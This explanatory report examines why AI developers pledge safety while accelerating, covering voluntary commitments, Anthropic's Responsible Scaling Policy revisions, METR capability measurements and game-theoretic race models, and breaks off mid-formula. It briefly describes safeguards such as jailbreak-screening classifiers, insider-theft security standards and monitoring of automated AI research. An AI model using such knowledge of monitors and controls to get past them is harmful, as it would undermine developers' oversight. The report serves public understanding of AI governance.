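# Why AI developers pledge safety while speeding up development: the competing explanations

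## What have AI developers promised, and how fast have their systems improved?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, these companies and several others have warned that AI could cause catastrophes, published promises about how they will keep it safe, and released more capable models each year. The companies and their critics have offered at least six explanations for this behavior. Several can be true at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one explains.

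### The pledges

A safety pledge is any public promise about safety that a developer makes without a legal duty to make it. Developers have made such pledges to governments, in policies they write for themselves, and in statements by their executives. The main dates are these:

- May 2023: the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
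- 21 July 2023: seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more join in September, and Apple in July 2024.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. A few days later sixteen organisations agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
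- February 2025: four more companies join the Seoul commitments.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause.

The first seven companies to sign at the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to reward or at least help outsiders who found flaws. They would label AI-generated content, publish their systems' limits, and study harms to society. The last of the eight commitments was to develop and deploy advanced AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

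In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep these terms until regulation covered much the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, while the September commitments applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. This change brought in companies some way behind the leaders. Neither round set penalties or assigned anyone to monitor compliance.

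The Seoul commitments were more demanding. Signatories to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risks below its thresholds. In the UK government's press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to follow. The signatories included Zhipu from China and G42 from Abu Dhabi, and MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai had joined them. Alibaba, Baidu and others signed a separate Chinese list, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*.

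A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. Its basic unit is the if-then commitment, which describes a level of ability, called a capability threshold, and the safeguards that must be in place if a model reaches it. Anthropic (2023) built its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, around catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Under this commitment, the company promised to stop scaling up its models or delay their release whenever its safety procedures fell behind.

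By late 2025 twelve companies had frameworks of this kind, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), which also found the commitments hard to verify from outside. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund list California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among the laws that build on company frameworks. Some of the voluntary pledges of 2023 are therefore now legal duties, and only the promises that go beyond the law are still voluntary.

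Executives' statements are the loosest kind of commitment. Many are warnings that promise nothing, but they show what the people in charge say they believe. In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic compared AI with an imaginary car industry in which any new car model might unexpectedly gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. The company said the threats were limited at the time but likely to become very serious at some unknown point in the near future. By 2026 rival developers were publicly calling for a slowdown.

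### The speed

The most quoted measure of AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do. Its researchers introduced the "50% time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They hire skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. Then they have an AI model attempt the same tasks repeatedly and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the people needed. The curve has the form

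chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half. That value of h is the model's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much sooner. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The comparison is with people new to the job, such as freelance contractors, who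 would be slower than someone who already knew the project.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 it was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al. 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little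 over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

The growth trend is more certain than the estimate for any single model. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval is wide because METR's older task set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carrying the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

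A more serious limitation is that METR's trend covers tasks with answers a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error at enormous scale. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, reports acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models' judgement has lagged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the results useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier clearly below it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work, and finds the extrapolated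 horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. His figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat the horizon as a measure of whole jobs, but they still show real-work horizons growing at OpenAI between June and October 2026, although much more slowly.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used evidence from inside the company to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI's contribution to the research was probably responsible for most of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the range around the estimate is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers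 speed up.

The other common measure is computing power, which developers need both to train models and to run them. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, Epoch AI) reports that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total computing power in existence has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, so their percentage growth has slowed, although more computing power is being added than ever. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) mentions signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

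A company's own computing budget is more useful than world chip sales for explaining why developers speed up, because the company sets its budget, while no one in particular decides world sales. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic, which had the earliest safety framework, has thus been increasing its spending faster than OpenAI, its larger rival.

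### Three different puzzles

People who call the companies hypocritical often have different complaints, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

One complaint is that developers are building a technology they call dangerous. When Anthropic (2023) announced its framework, it said that more capable models would create great economic and social value but also "increasingly severe risks", and it then went on to build them. This would be puzzling even if no company had made a pledge. Explaining it requires knowing what developers believe would happen if they stopped, and whether they think the expected benefits, to the world or to themselves, outweigh the danger.

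Promising care while speeding up is different, because care and speed conflict only if care takes time that the developer is unwilling to spend. A company that promises to test each model before release can keep its promise while releasing models twice as often if it tests them twice as fast. Judging whether a developer has kept such a promise requires looking at its wording and at whether tests and safeguards keep up with the models. A time horizon that doubles every few months does not show that anyone has broken a promise.

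The last complaint is that developers break or weaken their promises. A developer breaks a promise by acting against it while it is in force, for example by releasing a model without the promised tests, and weakens one by rewriting it, usually before keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026. Until then, it had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The new version dropped that language, though Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place. Outsiders can document a rewrite by comparing dated versions of the text, but breaches are harder to establish because much of the relevant conduct happens inside the company.

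### Six explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that the pledges never required developers to slow down. Developers promised tests, reports and safeguards, but few committed to a particular pace. The second is that competition forces speed. On this view, developers face a collective-action problem: all would gain from restraint, but each has reason not to be restrained alone. The third is that developers sincerely believe going ahead is safer than stopping, because less careful companies or states would otherwise take the lead. The fourth is that pledges are signals to customers, regulators, employees or the public. A pledge is a costly signal if an insincere company would find it too burdensome to make, and cheap talk if it is equally easy to make whether or not the company means it. The fifth is that nobody enforces the pledges, so a company loses little by ignoring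 them. The sixth is that investors decide, because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing has to satisfy the people who provide the money.

These accounts differ in what they lead one to expect of a developer when its circumstances change.

| Explanation | When a pledge becomes expensive | When rivals slow down | When a government introduces a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
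| The pledges never required slowness | Keeps to the wording and carries on at the same pace | Carries on; it never promised a pace | Complies with the wording; slows only if the law itself limits pace |
| Competition forces speed | Weakens the pledge and points to rivals | Slows too, if it can check that they really have | Accepts a penalty that binds every rival; resists one that binds it alone |
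| Going ahead is safer | Drops whatever would cost it its lead and keeps the rest of its safety work | Slows only if the less careful rivals have slowed | Supports a penalty that restrains less careful rivals |
| Pledges are signals | Keeps the pledge while an important audience is watching; otherwise lets it fade | Makes a visible gesture to match them | Looks for new promises beyond the law, since obeying it no longer sets a company apart |
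| Nobody enforces the pledges | Breaks the pledge or lets it lapse | Carries on and gains ground | Starts to comply, more so the larger and likelier the penalty |
| Investors decide | Keeps the pledge only as far as revenue and fundraising allow | Carries on and takes their customers, unless investors want caution | Complies if the penalty exceeds the profit from ignoring it |

The first column does the least to separate the explanations, since under most of them we would expect a pledge to weaken somewhat once it becomes a burden. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment fits several of them. Williams and Freund report that the company mainly cited a collective-action problem, in which it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not. This closely matches the competition explanation. But Anthropic added that if it fell behind it would lose the ability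 to do safety research, which fits the explanation that developers believe going ahead is safer. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause, and someone who stresses the lack of enforcement could say that Anthropic dropped the promise because nobody could make it keep it.

They also say that the old policy had the side effect of giving Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to stop. A company that judges whether the condition in its own pledge has been met can therefore avoid an expensive pledge without visibly breaking it.

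Rivals slowing down would be a much better test. If competition is the main cause, a developer should slow down with them; if the cause is investors or the absence of enforcement, it should take the opportunity to pull ahead. Anthropic's 2026 policy contains a rough prediction of this sort. Under the old version, Anthropic started from strong safeguards, and a "competitor clause" let it relax them if rivals did not have comparable ones. Under the new one, Williams and Freund explain, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it gains a clear lead. If a developer did not follow its rivals in slowing down or strengthening safeguards, that would count against the competition explanation, whatever reasons the developer gave.

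## Did the pledges ever require developers to slow down?

The simplest explanation is that developers have not contradicted themselves, because they promised to be careful without committing to any particular pace. This is true of most of the pledges. A company could meet all eight of the 2023 White House commitments by testing, securing and documenting its models, however quickly it built new ones.

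A few pledges did mention stopping. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all. Anthropic had made its pause commitment in 2023. These promises are all conditional, and the company that made each one largely decides whether its condition holds. OpenAI judges which projects share its values, and the Seoul signatories set their own risk thresholds. Whether the promises required developers to slow down therefore depends on how likely the conditions were to arise, and on what the companies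 did as those conditions came closer.

### How an if-then commitment works

A safety framework with a pause commitment works in four steps:

1. The developer describes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for that ability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer applies a stricter set of safeguards.
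4. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer stops training or holds back the model until they are.

Only the last step forces a company to slow down, and a company that starts building its safeguards early enough may never reach it.

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is the best-documented example. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of 2023 and a stricter ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the current threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

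Testing for this proved harder than Anthropic had expected. The company reports that its models began passing most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

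In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The most important were classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Anthropic's October 2024 plans described classifiers that would reassess an answer as each piece appeared and could cut it off partway through. The plans also called for a cheap model to scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The company would vet users with a legitimate need, such as safety testers, and adjust the restrictions for them. It would also patch new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, as people found them. Other ASL-3 measures protected the model weights against theft, partly by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems at once.

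Anthropic never took the final step, because the safeguards were ready. It says it introduced them at reasonable cost. They still took a lot of work, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, for example to keep the classifiers cheap to run and to decide which customers could have exemptions. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The biological threshold thus changed what Anthropic did without visibly slowing it down, as one would expect if the pledges permit scaling.

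A developer whose safeguards are running late can also avoid a pause by changing the definition of the safeguards, instead of the schedule for its models. Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard in the same month, on 14 May 2025, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic adopted it in the month it had to meet the standard.

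### Exceptions for rivals

Developers also wrote exceptions into their frameworks. In the 2023 post introducing the idea, which Karnofsky quotes, METR warned that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It proposed letting a developer continue if the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. A developer using this exception was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

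The competitor clause in Anthropic's first policy covered only an "extreme emergency", such as one in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Williams and Freund explain that the second version, of October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer, not necessarily a bad actor, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would invest significantly in arguing to the US government for regulation.

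Other developers made similar reservations. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta promised in its framework that month to stop developing any model that reached its highest risk level. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model might not count if someone else's already posed the same danger.

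If every framework contains such a clause, one developer that skips its safeguards can release all the others from theirs, so each promise is about as strong as the safeguards of the least careful company near the frontier. The Seoul wording contained no such exception, so the companies' own policies were looser than the international pledge most of them had signed.

### The dispute over conditional pauses

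People who worried about AI disagreed from the start about whether responsible scaling policies were a workable way to pause or a licence to continue. In October 2023 Simeon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the policies lacked basic features of risk management in other dangerous industries, such as a stated level of acceptable risk. He also argued that even their name implied that companies could go on scaling.

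Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies that month in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He pointed out that a bare demand for a pause does not specify what would allow work to resume, whereas an if-then commitment states both when to stop and what to fix. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thought good policies would make effective regulation more likely but could not replace it, because not every developer would adopt them and nobody would oversee them adequately. Karnofsky hoped that people who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree to pause under certain conditions, and that governments would then write those conditions into law.

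The defenders were therefore relying on governments more than the wording of the policies suggested. Karnofsky now writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. The policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks, none of which required any company to stop alone. Yet in its first policy, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when its safety procedures fell behind. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger cited that sentence and replied that they were very clear and printed in bold on the second page, as Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

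People who helped create or defend the policies have described them very differently. On Karnofsky's account, the simplest explanation is right and developers never really promised to slow down alone. But an ordinary reader of the 2023 text would have found such a promise.

### How Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy before it dropped the pause commitment. The changes most relevant to slowing down were these:

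| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause or delay when safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a reasoned case that a model is well short of a threshold; broadens the competitor clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
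| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, request external reviews |
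| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research again |

Version 2.1 attracted less attention than version 3.0, but it made an important change to the pause commitment. In 2023 Hubinger had pointed to a commitment that, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, it would define the conditions for halting scaling beyond that level. Anthropic dropped a commitment of this kind in version 2.1, about two months before it activated ASL-3. It explained that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, so it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. As a result, it reached ASL-3 with the next set of safeguards still largely undefined.

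Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Along with the pause commitment, Anthropic removed the "public commitment" wording that was still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It made protecting model weights against theft by states a recommendation for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic had previously promised to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Williams and Freund point out that it dropped both that threshold and the promise.

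Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them, as well as a roadmap of safety goals on which it would grade its own progress. These goals are not binding, but the company has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system was meant to perform at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks.

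An appendix also retains a limited promise to delay. It applies in two situations involving "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case themselves, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Waiting would weaken Anthropic's competitive position least in these situations, because its rivals would be either far behind or equally careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

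### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy is a collective-action problem: if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

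Anthropic's other reasons for dropping the promise seem to have less to do with rivals. One way to check is to ask whether each would still justify dropping it if Anthropic had no rivals.

Without rivals, an ambiguous test result would only delay Anthropic's model, since the company could hold it back until the laboratory trial ended. The ambiguity is a good argument against thresholds that trigger safeguards automatically, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not wait. It is a bigger problem for Anthropic's original plan, which was to reach a threshold and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. They are unlikely to be persuaded by ambiguous evidence.

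Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and had come to favor growth and competitiveness over safety. This complaint is also indirectly about competition, because regulation would have stopped rivals from taking advantage of a pause.

The argument that no company can build certain safeguards alone is partly technical. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models' use so severely that the effect would be similar. Keeping the old promise would therefore have required a very large sacrifice, but a company without rivals could still have kept it.

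Even without competitors, the company would have an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because a pause would reduce its revenue. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite removed that threshold, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it. The company admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

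Karnofsky also complains of wasted effort, another problem that has little to do with rivals. The company's designers set targets based on what would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could reach them. He thinks impossible targets led people either to work on approaches that were unlikely to succeed or to hope that the threshold was far away, and that the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from more ordinary security. In his experience, people get more done when goals are ambitious but achievable.

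These are sensible reasons for designing the policy differently, and some of them would persuade even a company with no rivals. But they mostly explain why the pause commitment was likely to take effect and why a pause would be painful. To explain why Anthropic should go ahead anyway, its defenders rely on what other developers would do during a pause. That counts against the simplest explanation, at least for this pledge, because a company has no need to remove a promise that requires nothing of it.

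Karnofsky and the policy also describe the competition differently. Anthropic calls it a collective-action problem, which implies that its rivals would also prefer to slow down if everyone did. Karnofsky does not see the race as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity, and that an agreement would be difficult even if each company could trust the others to keep it. He also says the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and was not prompted by high risk from current models or recent disappointment with regulation.

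### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund were initially quite negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and later used the competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

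They also had serious criticisms. A public pause would have been a credible sign of danger, but a report in which a company admits high risk and justifies release anyway will not provoke the same reaction. Other companies might cite Anthropic's example when weakening their own frameworks, without publishing anything comparable to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. And if the problem really is one of collective action, they argue, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

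Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but he insists that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he says the company should answer for gaining trust and goodwill from a promise it could not keep.

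Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had always included language about rivals in it. He accepts that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Both sides agree that outsiders took the promise to be firmer than it was, and neither believes the company should have paused merely because the old text required it. They disagree about whether a promise that its maker can rewrite at any time counts as a commitment. The impression the pledges gave matters as well as their fine print when judging the simplest explanation, since pledging while speeding up looks contradictory largely because the pledges sounded stronger than they were.

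### The threshold for automated research

In November 2026 Anthropic reached a point where its old and new policies would have had very different consequences. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, a company-wide doubling of the rate of progress meets this threshold if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to produce still faster progress. Because AI progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years' worth of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81.

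On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time test results show it. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the company's risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that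 point. That factor is 0.03 below the threshold, a difference far too small to measure reliably, which supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds.

Under the current policy, meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for signs of trouble, and publish its findings with outside review, but not to pause. The old policy was stricter. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 defined the threshold in the same way that Anthropic had earlier defined its highest level of automated research. In February Karnofsky wrote that most people understood that level to require protection against state-backed attackers, which he considered unachievable without something close to a pause. He also wrote that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing such thresholds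 within two years. It took less than nine months. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold, so it no longer exactly matches the old level. But if the old policy had still been in force, the company would very likely have had to slow down sharply, invoke its competitor clause or rewrite the promise under much greater pressure.

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy's list of steps for the threshold did not require this, and two days later Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current. The pause was also narrower than the one Anthropic had promised in 2023, which covered both scaling up and releasing models. A developer that holds back a release can keep training models and using them internally.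 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry should slow down.

Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Whether this pause qualifies depends on how long it lasts and what it costs. It already weakens the view that the wording of the companies' pledges explains their pace, because Anthropic kept scaling while it had a pause commitment and held back its models nine months after dropping that commitment.

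## Can competition push a developer to build what it thinks is dangerous?

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pause commitment was that a company pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. This argument would suit any company that wanted to go fast, so it needs testing. Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races since at least 2013. In most of them, a self-interested developer that judges the danger correctly can still do best by going ahead, sometimes even when it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the technology. The models differ on how dangerous AI has to be before developers would rather slow down, and on whether developers could then trust each other enough to do it.

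### Trading safety for speed

The best-known early model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each starts with some level of capability and chooses how much safety to aim for, knowing that safety will slow it down. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) summarizes the rules. A team with capability x and safety s has a performance of x − s. The team with the highest performance wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

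Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and another 0.5. If both choose full safety (s = 1), the stronger team wins and there is no danger. But the weaker team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.9, accepting a risk of disaster slightly above 10%. The stronger team can then retake the lead with a smaller cut, and so on.

How far a team cuts safety depends partly on enmity, the model's term for how much a team would mind a rival winning. A team that would be almost as happy with a rival's success has little reason to risk a disaster to prevent it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that a firm might prefer losing to a disaster because being first may not be worth very much, or because the disaster might damage an economy the firm depends on. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when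 taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the paper also finds that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other. In the example, the weaker team knows that a small cut in safety would be enough to win.

Emery and colleagues, in a preliminary draft, trace the result about information to two extreme assumptions. One is that the slightest lead guarantees victory. If luck also matters, openness often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart stop cutting corners. The other is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When the losers' systems are dangerous too, each team is tempted to rely on the others' safety work, and trailing teams tend to be the most careless. The case where losers' systems are also dangerous is closer to today's industry, where people use several companies' models at once and no company has won.

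### More competitors, more risk

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI might cause a catastrophe that harms every firm, whichever of them built it.

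If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger proportion of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A firm with no rivals can take extra time without losing the prize, but if it has many, one of them would probably win during the delay.

The model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI. Above it they expect to lose from AGI, and race anyway. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose n firms race on equal terms for a prize of 100, and a catastrophe with probability p costs each of them 80. Each firm then expects

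(1 − p) × 100/n − p × 80

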